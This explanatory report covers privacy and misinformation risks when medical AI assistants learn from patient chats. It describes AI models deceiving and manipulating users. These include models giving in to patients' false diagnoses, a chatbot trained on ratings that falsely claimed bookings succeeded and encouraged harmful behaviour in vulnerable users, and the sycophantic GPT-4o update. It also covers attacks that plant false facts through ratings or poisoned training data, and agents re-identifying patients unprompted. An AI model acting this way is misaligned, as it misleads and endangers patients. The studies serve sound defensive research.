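A study that sets out to identify people doesn't show how often anyone would try. An operator can restrict the data to a few approved staff, record what they open and prevent them from copying it. It can also require recipients to sign a contract that forbids re-identification. Most people with access would have little reason to identify a stranger with a minor illness, and an employee who tried out of curiosity would risk their job.

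The EDPB partly accepts this argument, agreeing that strong access controls can leave outsiders with no realistic way to reach the data. But it treats contracts only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. It also cautions against relying on a lack of motive, because that is hard to prove and may change, and because people can identify someone by accident. It expects AI agents to make re-identification even easier, which would weaken any argument based on the effort required.

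AI agents that analyse the logs could identify patients by accident. In one experiment, Ko and colleagues gave models two made-up tables and asked for an ordinary analysis, without asking them to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 linked the one person who appeared in both tables in 77% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7% and zero, but made the analysis somewhat worse. An operator that uses agents to search its logs for bad advice should include such an instruction.

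The other argument for moderate redaction is that removing too much can discard medically important details. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) tested several redaction tools on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists. One tool found 93% of the sensitive words but also removed about 19% of the ordinary ones. Llama 3.3, a general language model, found 99% of the sensitive words and removed less than 2% of the ordinary ones. Better tools therefore remove fewer ordinary words, but some details are both identifying and medically important. If a patient with a cough is a baker, flour dust may be the cause, and a model trained on the conversation without her job could learn to overlook it.

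An operator can sometimes change an identifying detail but keep its medical meaning. It could replace "baker" with "works with flour", which describes a slightly larger group. Posada and colleagues moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so that six weeks between starting a drug and developing a cough stayed six weeks. They also replaced names with realistic invented ones, so if the software misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the fakes.

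### Public release and use inside one company

When an operator publishes conversations, anyone can download them, including the patient's neighbours and people with better tools ten years from now, and the operator can't take the copies back. Before publication, the operator should therefore audit each conversation, remove or rewrite the distinctive parts of the story, and withhold any conversation that remains easy to match to a patient, even if this makes the collection less useful. For most patient chats, publishing totals or invented examples would be safer.

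Inside the company, fewer people can see the data, and some of them can already look up the patient's account. De-identification still protects her from staff and contractors who don't need to know who she is, and it limits the harm if someone steals the training files. The operator can keep more medical detail in internal data, such as the baker's job, if it controls access and doesn't call the data anonymous. But if it offers the public a model trained on these conversations, the access controls on the files don't protect any details the model can repeat.

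## Can a trained model disclose a patient's information, and what prevents it?

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it better predicts the next word in its training text. Most of what the model retains is general, such as that lisinopril and a dry cough often come up together. But it can also retain one patient's exact words, or the facts of her case, and later reproduce them, which is called memorisation. Savine (2024) explains in *AI Safety* that, in theory, a model would fit its training text best by memorising all of it. A huge and varied collection of text mostly prevents this, but a few thousand conversations, repeated several times during training, give much less protection.

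Models are more likely to memorize repeated text, because each repetition pushes the weights further in the same direction. In 2022 Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Medical text is repetitive because doctors copy old notes into new ones, and a patient who chats with an assistant every week will keep restating her age, illness and medicines.

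### Three ways a model can disclose something

Suppose an operator has trained a model on the chats of the woman who takes lisinopril. If someone types the first half of one of her messages and the model completes it in her exact words, that is verbatim reproduction. The danger is limited because the person must already have part of the message, but the rest may tell them something they didn't know.

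A model can also disclose a patient's illness without copying any text, so a search for copied text would miss the disclosure. For example, if someone typed a patient's name and the date of her last appointment, the model might write a note about a woman whose blood pressure is hard to control.

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on with slightly more confidence, so an attacker who already has a patient's chat can test whether it was used by comparing the model's confidence on it and on similar chats. If the operator trained the model only on chats from an HIV clinic's patients, knowing that her chat was included reveals her diagnosis, even though the attacker learns nothing new from the chat itself.

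In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured verbatim reproduction after fine-tuning on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale that still contained names and dates. They gave the model the start of each record and checked what it wrote next. Across 10,000 responses, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages, though a model might guess some of the dates and ages. A manual check of 200 outputs that overlapped with the records found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use. A tool that looks only for standard identifiers wouldn't remove these details.

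Stopping training early doesn't prevent memorisation. The model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh pass through the data, but memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. An operator that picks the most accurate version will therefore pick one that has memorised some patients' information.

### What an attacker would need to know

In Li's test, the attacker already had part of the patient's record, which few people do. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what people with less access could learn. They further trained a model with 9 billion weights on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), HIV or an abortion.

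A model might guess a diagnosis correctly from someone's age and sex without having memorised anything. To distinguish guessing from memorisation, the researchers picked about 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half were in the training data, and about 50% of the patients in each half had the diagnosis. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. If the model did better on patients in the training data, memorisation was the likely reason.

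They report the results as AUROC, which is the chance that the model's output points more strongly to the diagnosis for a randomly chosen patient who has it than for a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC for patients in the training data | Gain over matched patients outside it |
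| --- | --- | --- |
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some of her medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Public facts about a patient therefore revealed almost nothing, but the details in an appointment reminder revealed a lot. A relative, a billing clerk or an abusive partner could easily have those details. With them, AUROC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, compared with only about 0.62 and 0.50 for matched patients outside the training data. Depression was much harder to recover, with an AUROC of 0.58.

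The AUROC figures count only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. Averaged over all levels of attacker knowledge, about a third of outputs mentioned abortion and about a third mentioned HIV, so an attacker would often learn nothing. When the model attributed HIV to a patient from appointment details, it was right every time. But nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% of the patients in the training data. Among ordinary patients, even a few false positives would make such an output far less reliable.

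The amount of copied text also overstates the danger. Given appointment details, the model copied at least one stretch of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from the patient's own notes in 96% of its outputs. But 36% of the memorised tokens were template text, such as "negative for chest pain", which reveals very little. Of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues think the model probably retained these passages because text was copied from earlier notes into later ones.

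These were identifiable notes rather than de-identified chats. The name and appointment date led the model to reveal the diagnosis because they appeared next to it in the training text. If an operator removes both before training, prompting with them should mostly stop working. But other details in a patient's story, such as her job driving the school bus and her daughter's wedding, could still reveal the diagnosis in the same way. Ronaghi and colleagues leave de-identified notes to future work. They tested a model that only continues text. Training it as a chat assistant might suppress the copying, or might make it more likely to answer questions about a patient.

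### Studies that found little or nothing

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) studied a model trained on de-identified hospital records that contain medical codes instead of sentences. The model predicted sensitive diagnoses not much better than chance when given only a patient's age, but reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 when given the first 50 codes of the patient's record.

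Much of that improvement may be ordinary medical inference. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, and a doctor might suspect the same. A more worrying case was a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. To test such cases, the researchers suggest changing a detail such as the patient's age. If the prediction stays the same after a small change, the model is probably using a general pattern, but if it disappears, the model may have memorised that person. In the two examples they show in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed the same for people of similar ages.

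Membership inference has been weak in most tests on medical models. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between records inside and outside the training data. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from a clinical model's training data with 10,000 others and got an AUROC of 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside pairs, the test correctly flagged 1.5% of the training pairs.

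Of these studies, *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) is the closest to patient chats. Bhujel fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on de-identified online conversations between doctors and patients. Even without special protection, six membership tests gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The model also reproduced none of the 25 made-up secrets that Bhujel planted in the training data.

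These results are compatible with those of Ronaghi and colleagues, whose patients had 14 notes each on average, with names attached and much of the text repeated. Nemecek and colleagues tested single question-and-answer pairs. An average can also hide a few badly exposed patients. If a model fully exposed 50 of 10,000 training records and revealed nothing about the rest, the AUROC would rise only from 0.5 to 0.5025. An operator should therefore check its most exposed patients as well as the average, especially patients with rare illnesses or many chats.

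### A mathematical limit on what one patient can reveal

Tests like these cover only the attacks that someone has thought of. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for any attack, including future ones. Take two sets of training data, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that D₁ contains one extra chat. Call the training procedure M, and let S be any set of models it might produce. Training is differentially private if

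Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D₁ and D₂ swapped. In words, adding or removing one chat can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ, which the studies below set at 1 in 100,000. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn about that chat from the model.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's chat was in the training data. Ignoring δ, this is the most that the finished model could raise that belief:

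| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | about 7.4 | 88% |
| 6 | about 403 | 99.8% |
| 8 | about 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 the attacker would still have real doubt, but at ε = 8 the guarantee permits near certainty. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε has therefore told patients very little. Real attacks are usually much less successful than the limit allows, but that reassurance comes from testing rather than the mathematical guarantee itself.

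To get the guarantee, developers calculate how each training example would change the model's weights, shrink any change that exceeds a fixed limit, add up the changes for a batch of examples, and add random noise to the total. The limit stops an unusual chat from having an unusually large effect on the model, and the noise hides the effect it still has.

Most guarantees, including Bhujel's, cover one training example, but a patient may supply many. Suppose a patient mentions lisinopril in all 40 of her chats. Protecting one chat means the model would be nearly the same without it, but the other 39 still mention lisinopril. Hiding her completely requires the model to be nearly the same without any of the 40. Each chat removed multiplies the limit by e^ε, so the limit for all 40 is e^(40ε). With ε = 1, that is about 235 quadrillion, which is too large to protect her.

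An operator can fix this by capping the combined effect of all her chats instead of the effect of each one, but it then has to add more noise or use fewer chats from each person. The cap also usually covers only the chats from one account. If her daughter asked about the cough from a second account, the guarantee for the mother's account doesn't cover the details the daughter shared.

Retraining on the same chats also weakens the guarantee. If an operator trains three successive versions on them, each with ε = 2, the combined guarantee against someone who compares the versions is ε = 6. An assistant updated every few months could reach a strict limit on total ε within a year.

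### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Private training has so far greatly reduced accuracy on clinical text. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained small models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, using about 45,000 summaries. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that were right with the share of correct codes that the model found, and has a maximum of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.52, while direct private training scored 0.26 at ε = 2 and 0.30 at ε = 6.

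The researchers' best private method reached 0.33 at ε = 6. They trained two larger models with differential privacy, one to write artificial summaries and the other to estimate how likely each code was, and then trained the small model on those models' output. Membership inference fell from an AUROC of 0.57 to about 0.5. In this experiment, the operator would have given up more than a third of the model's accuracy to stop an attack that did only slightly better than chance. The privacy guarantee also covers attacks the researchers didn't try, which may matter more.

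A panel of three AI judges gave Bhujel's private, preference-tuned model 2.86 overall, against 2.40 for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. But the judges didn't rate a preference-tuned model without privacy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of privacy. On a test of biomedical research questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, while every private version scored between 53% and 55%. The private models answered "yes" to nearly every question, and got at most 13% right where the answer was "no", compared with 53% for ordinary fine-tuning. This bias toward "yes" would be dangerous in a medical assistant, and it can't be detected from the average score.

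Some developers add the noise to the text itself, replacing words at random with similar ones before anyone uses it. Miranda, Yan and colleagues tried this on 102 intensive-care notes in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026). At ε = 8, a model trained on the altered notes to recognise drugs and disorders saw its F1 fall from 0.91 to below 0.2. One of their two methods uses a looser definition of privacy, so its ε isn't directly comparable with other ε values.

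All of these experiments used small models and modest amounts of data. With more patients, the noise should harm the model's performance less, because the same amount of noise matters less when it is added to the changes from a million chats than to those from a thousand. A company with many millions of users may therefore be able to offer a privacy guarantee that would make a single hospital's model useless. None of these studies tested whether this holds for medical advice.

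### What the other protections stop

Operators can combine several cheaper protections, each of which blocks some kinds of disclosure and leaves others open.

| Protection | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing duplicates | Much of the extra memorisation that comes from repeated text | Memorisation of a striking story told once, or of a fact the patient repeats in new words |
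| Federated learning | Pooling raw chats in one place, where one breach could expose them all | Memorisation by the finished model |
| Synthetic conversations | Direct training of the final model on real chats | Copying of a real story by the model that writes them |
| Reporting only group patterns | Patients' words entering the model's weights | Leaks through the summaries, unless they have a formal guarantee |

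Removing duplicates takes few resources and is usually worth doing, but in medicine, a program that deletes repeated sentences could delete safety warnings that pharmacists rightly give everyone. An operator can keep one good copy of each warning, or exempt these warnings from deletion, since they reveal nothing about any patient.

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. This suits hospitals that can't legally share their chat logs. But the combined model can still memorise a patient's details, so federated learning needs differential privacy as well to limit what the model retains. An attacker who intercepts the weight changes may also be able to reconstruct some of the chat text used to compute them.

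Synthetic conversations come from a model that has usually trained on real ones. If that model trained with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers the text it generates and any model trained on that text. But text generated this way has been poor. In Dufour and Duncan's test, models trained on it scored about 0.22 at every level of ε. *SynBench* (2025) found a similar problem on a biomedical dataset, where a classifier scored about 72 when trained on the original text, 65 on synthetic text without a privacy guarantee, and 25 to 28 on synthetic text with one. Most of that loss therefore came from the privacy noise rather than from using synthetic text.

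### Learning from groups of conversations

An operator may not need to train on patients' words. If it can learn that many people on ACE inhibitors ask about a cough and that the assistant often suggests cough syrup, its clinicians can write new examples that correct the mistake, and the operator can train the model on those instead.

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, produces this kind of pattern. One model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A second model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group, and another checks the summaries for private information. People who study the results see only the summaries.

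None of these steps comes with a mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of the system on their own computers, using invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. Their attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and could read the summaries. The attacker identified the patient's disease in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when the summary revealed a disease. The share of vulnerable chats fell as the researchers added more conversations to the data.

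Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how practical the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it opened the system to some outside researchers in a pilot and published summaries from it. It reported that outside testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers' audit didn't consider someone who knows about a study and adds conversations to influence it. Both points seem fair. The attack would be hard to carry out among millions of real chats, but publishing the summaries gives more people a reason to try.

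*Urania* (2025) describes a system that does much the same job but uses differential privacy throughout. It extracts keywords from the conversations and adds noise when it groups the conversations and counts the keywords, so its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a language model correctly identifying private information. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026) reported that Google had used the system to study real conversations about making and editing images. The method is therefore practical at a large company, although that study didn't involve health.

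Group summaries are designed to hide rare events, whether or not they come with a privacy guarantee. This is a drawback in medicine because a dangerous error may affect only 20 patients, so clinicians still need to read some individual conversations.

### When a patient withdraws after training

If the woman withdraws her consent, the operator can delete her chats from its files within days and leave them out of the next model's training data. But the current model was already trained on them and may stay in use for months.

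The only way to be sure that a model has learned nothing from a patient's chats is to retrain it without them. For a large general model, this could cost many millions of dollars. It may be feasible for a small medical model, because the operator can return to the general model it was built from and repeat only the fine-tuning. Dufour and Duncan's ordinary fine-tuning took about three hours. A pharmacy with a similar model could collect withdrawal requests and retrain every month.

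Operators can also plan for withdrawals. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. When a patient withdraws, the operator retrains only the model that used her data. All 40 of her chats should go into the same part, or one request could require retraining nearly every model. The drawback is that each model learns from fewer patients.

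An option that takes less computing is unlearning, which means training the finished model further to make certain text or facts less likely to appear. It often hides information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested such methods on material that included news articles and books. Methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities left about 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. After the researchers compressed the models, a routine way to reduce the computing resources needed to run them, about 83% was recoverable. A model could therefore pass its operator's deletion test and still reveal the information after compression.

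Ordinary updates don't reliably erase old data either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on exam questions and compared the clinical guideline passages it had memorised before and after. Between 62% and 87% of the memorised passages were common to both versions, depending on how much of a passage the researchers supplied. This suggests that an operator can't rely on later training to erase earlier data, although the study used guidelines rather than patient chats and didn't try to remove the memorised passages.

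The operator may also be unable to prove that a removal worked. It could run a membership test on the patient's chats afterwards, but on medical models such tests are often only about as accurate as guessing. If the test couldn't detect her chats before the removal, failing to detect them afterwards isn't evidence that the removal worked. A better check is to train a comparison model without her chats and see whether the two models behave alike, but an operator able to do this could release the comparison model instead.

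De-identification can make withdrawal harder. If the operator deleted the account number from every training file, it can't tell which chats belong to a patient who wants to withdraw. It can keep a separate, locked list that connects accounts to training examples, but this makes the files easier to link back to patients. The operator also can't remove a patient's data from copies of the model that other people have already downloaded, so it should ask patients for specific consent to release the model's weights before doing so.

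## How can learning from users spread a medical misconception?

One patient's mistake can reach other patients if the operator trains its assistant on her conversation. Suppose the woman on lisinopril had asked, "My blood pressure has been normal for a month, so I'm cured and can stop the pills, right?" For most people in her position, the readings are normal because of the pills. Her mistake could spread in five steps:

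1. She puts a false belief into her question, here that normal readings mean she is cured.
2. The assistant agrees with her.
3. She presses thumbs-up.
4. The operator trains the next version on her rating and on the ratings of others who made the same mistake, which makes the assistant more likely to agree.
5. More people hear that they can stop their pills. Some of them tell relatives or bring the idea into their own chats, and the loop starts again.

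Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, with different models and often with simulated patients. The evidence is fairly good for the first four steps and weak for the last.

### False beliefs in patients' questions

*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces HealthChat-11K, a collection of about 11,000 real health conversations, with 25,000 user messages, drawn from two public sets of chatbot logs. The paper examines leading questions about treatment, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?" rather than "What is the best drug for my condition?" Leading questions made up about 23% of the messages that asked for a treatment recommendation, and they appeared in about 33% of the conversations that included such a request.

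A leading question can be sensible, because the drug it names may be the right one, so two clinicians read 75 of the leading questions. One judged 26 inappropriate and the other 28, but both rejected only 18 (24%). That would mean about 1 in 18 treatment messages contained a suggestion that both clinicians rejected (23% × 24% = 5.5%). The figure rises to 11% if it includes all 36 questions that at least one clinician rejected.

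Some of these people asked what dose to take of a herb or supplement that wasn't an accepted treatment for their condition. One parent wanted to carry out a procedure on a child at home. The chatbot replied that only a professional should do the procedure, but it also explained how to do it.

Paruchuri and colleagues didn't measure how often the chatbots went along with such suggestions, partly because many of the replies came from models that are now years old.

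### When the model agrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured it in nine models, using 1,391 cases adapted from medical exam questions and case reports. Each model read a patient's description of their symptoms and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a different diagnosis three times, without mentioning any new symptoms.

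On average, the models moved the patient's false diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the false diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models that most people would use, did best, at 10.7% and 15.7%. Some older models also accepted diseases the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so in 50% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

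When the simulated patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. This is bad for the patient, but it doesn't necessarily spread a misconception, because a model that switches to a third diagnosis isn't repeating what the patient believes. The 23.2% figure is therefore the relevant one for the feedback loop.

The simulated patients used more medical language than most real ones would, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. But Manoranjan and colleagues describe a real case, that of Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and they contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late.

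Models give in much less often on questions with a settled answer. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 questions based on US government health websites. In half of the trials, the user put a false claim in the first question. In the other half, the model answered first and the user then challenged it, and the researchers kept only the trials in which that first answer was correct. These are the shares of trials in which the model accepted the false claim:

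| Condition | False claim in the first question | Challenge after a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trials | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| User claims no medical training | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| User claims to be a physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| Model doesn't have the verified answer | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Model has the verified answer in its instructions | 1.3% | 6.3% |

A model may also respond differently to an article depending on when the patient mentions it. Citing several invented sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim in the first question (3.1%, against 2.0% with no source), but less likely to accept one raised to challenge an answer they had given (5.7%, against 8.7%). Ping and colleagues found that the models examined the evidence more closely after they had given an answer.

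The gap between 7% and 23% probably has several causes. Ping's users objected once instead of three times, the two studies tested different models, and a textbook fact is easier to defend than a diagnosis based only on symptoms.

Both averages can hide the beliefs most likely to spread. Ping and colleagues found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. After a challenge, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 16 times as high for a question of the kind that models often got wrong as for an average question. An assistant can therefore spread a misconception that it tends to accept when challenged, even if it resists others.

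More medical knowledge may not be enough to fix this. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, models complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognise them as wrong. Medical fine-tuning helped in Manoranjan's test, but MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, still accepted invented diseases in about one conversation in four, about half as often as the original.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

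In some studies, patients approve of wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. A patient has even less reason to object when the assistant confirms something she already believes, and she would give her thumbs-up long before any harm occurred.

Combining the rates above gives a very rough idea of how many wrong answers could win approval. The low estimate uses Ping's 2.5% for false claims in a first question, and the high one uses Manoranjan's 23.2%. The last row uses 87%, the share of ratings in which lay readers judged GPT-3's low-accuracy answers valid.

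| Stage | Out of 1,000,000 messages asking about treatment |
| --- | --- |
| The question is leading | 230,000 |
| Both clinicians would reject the suggestion | about 55,000 |
| The assistant agrees anyway | about 1,400 to 12,800 |
| The user thinks the answer is valid | about 1,200 to 11,100 |

If 1 in 100 of those last users left a rating, the operator would collect between 12 and 111 thumbs-ups for bad suggestions. These ratings would be spread across many different mistakes, so most mistaken beliefs would get only one or two. But the largest assistants answer health questions from hundreds of millions of people a week, so a common misconception could get hundreds of approving ratings fairly quickly.

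User ratings have already helped make a widely used model more sycophantic. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and started withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

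OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

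The ratings weren't the only possible cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation doesn't include an experiment that separates the effects of these changes, or describe how the update changed medical advice.

User approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It had therefore used the same kind of feedback to shape the model and to help decide whether to release it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

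In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns mainly from user approval. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book tickets and met an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users gave it bad ratings when it admitted the error. A patient who can't feel her blood pressure rising may likewise be unable to tell that a chatbot's answer is wrong.

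In another task, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users wanted this encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

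An operator that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss a problem affecting 2% of users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the chatbot's harmful behaviour barely changed, but its scores on safety tests improved. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users in subtler ways.

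These users were simulated, with descriptions written to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real patients are harder to classify, but they do reveal such traits when they talk about their health. For example, a patient who writes that she hates taking pills gives the model a strong hint about which answer she would like.

### Planting a false fact on purpose

So far, this section has assumed that everyone in the feedback loop is honest. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one malicious user could plant a false fact using only the chat window and the rating buttons. The experiment used small models with 7 billion weights and 2,000 training examples, 10% of which came from the attacker's ratings.

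The false facts were about invented things, such as an animal that doesn't exist. The model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The attack mostly failed on open questions, the kind patients usually ask. The model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, the model stated the false fact in 16% of its answers to open questions. Few people would give 5,000 ratings, and an operator should notice anyone who did.

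The paper's highest figures, 97% in multiple choice and 93% in open answers, come from a different test, in which the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data. This test shows that preference tuning can change what a model states as fact as well as its tone. An ordinary user can't add to the training data directly, so the figures don't measure what one user could achieve.

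In a multiple-choice test with false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings and much less on their share of the total. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The operator of a widely used medical assistant therefore can't assume that ratings from honest users will outweigh a few hundred malicious ones.

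The attack also worked better when it strengthened something the model could already do. It got the model to write insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks, probably because the original training data contained plenty of insecure code. Popular medical misconceptions are also common in training data, so they may be easier to strengthen than a belief in an invented animal, though Hillel and colleagues didn't test any medical misconceptions.

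Someone could also plant misinformation in a model's original training text, without rating any answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a popular training collection with medical misinformation. In a collection of a billion words, that would be 10,000 words. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements but did as well as clean models on the usual medical tests. The rise in harmful answers was modest, at 4.8% according to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

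Operators have several defences, and each works against a different problem:

- **Limits per user.** The attacker in the main *LLM Hypnosis* test supplied 200 ratings. If an operator counted at most five ratings from any account, the attacker would need 40 accounts. A limit does nothing about a misconception that thousands of honest patients share.
- **Reading the training data.** Experts can check a sample, but checking everything that goes into a large model is impractical and far too expensive, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*.
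- **Checks against trusted sources.** Software can compare a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as the fact that lisinopril can cause a cough.

Alber and colleagues tested a check of this last kind, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. That share would probably be higher in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports that the check runs on ordinary computers and works with any model.

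A knowledge graph is best at simple relationships between drugs, diseases and side effects. It might not catch the answer "Yes, you can stop now that your readings are normal", because the answer uses every medical term correctly and the mistake is in the reasoning.

### When everyone hears the same answer

A false belief may also be more convincing from an assistant than from a neighbour. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that models often add causes and scientific-sounding language to false health claims, which makes them seem more plausible and easier to remember. A patient who vaguely believed she was cured might come away with the explanation that her arteries had "reset".

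Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of what could happen next. It has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same quantity. This could be how much blood pressure rises when people stop their pills. Everyone keeps collecting evidence that is noisy but right on average. They also exchange opinions:

1. The AI combines all the people's current estimates, giving each one a weight of λ₁.
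2. Each person combines the AI's estimate with their own evidence, giving the AI a weight of λ₂.

A weight of 1 means fully accepting the other side's stated confidence, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it is partly based on what they told it earlier. So they count their own opinion twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

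Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies this recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, because the AI adds up N − 1 opinions, each scaled by λ₁, and each person then scales the total by λ₂. If the result is above 1, the group settles on a false value. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. With one AI and 100 people, N is 101:

| λ₁ (AI's trust in each person) | λ₂ (each person's trust in the AI) | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | One unit of recycled confidence after five trips | Where the group ends up |
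| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.03 | The truth |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 | 32 | A false value |

In the first case, old opinions lose influence and new evidence comes to determine what the group believes. In the second, recycled confidence keeps doubling while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the evidence can never outweigh it and the group keeps its early errors.

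"False" here means only that the final value isn't exactly right. If the early evidence was good, the group could still settle very close to the truth. This is less reassuring for blood pressure pills, because patients' errors are probably in the same direction. Patients don't feel their blood pressure rise, so stopping the pills will seem harmless to many of them.

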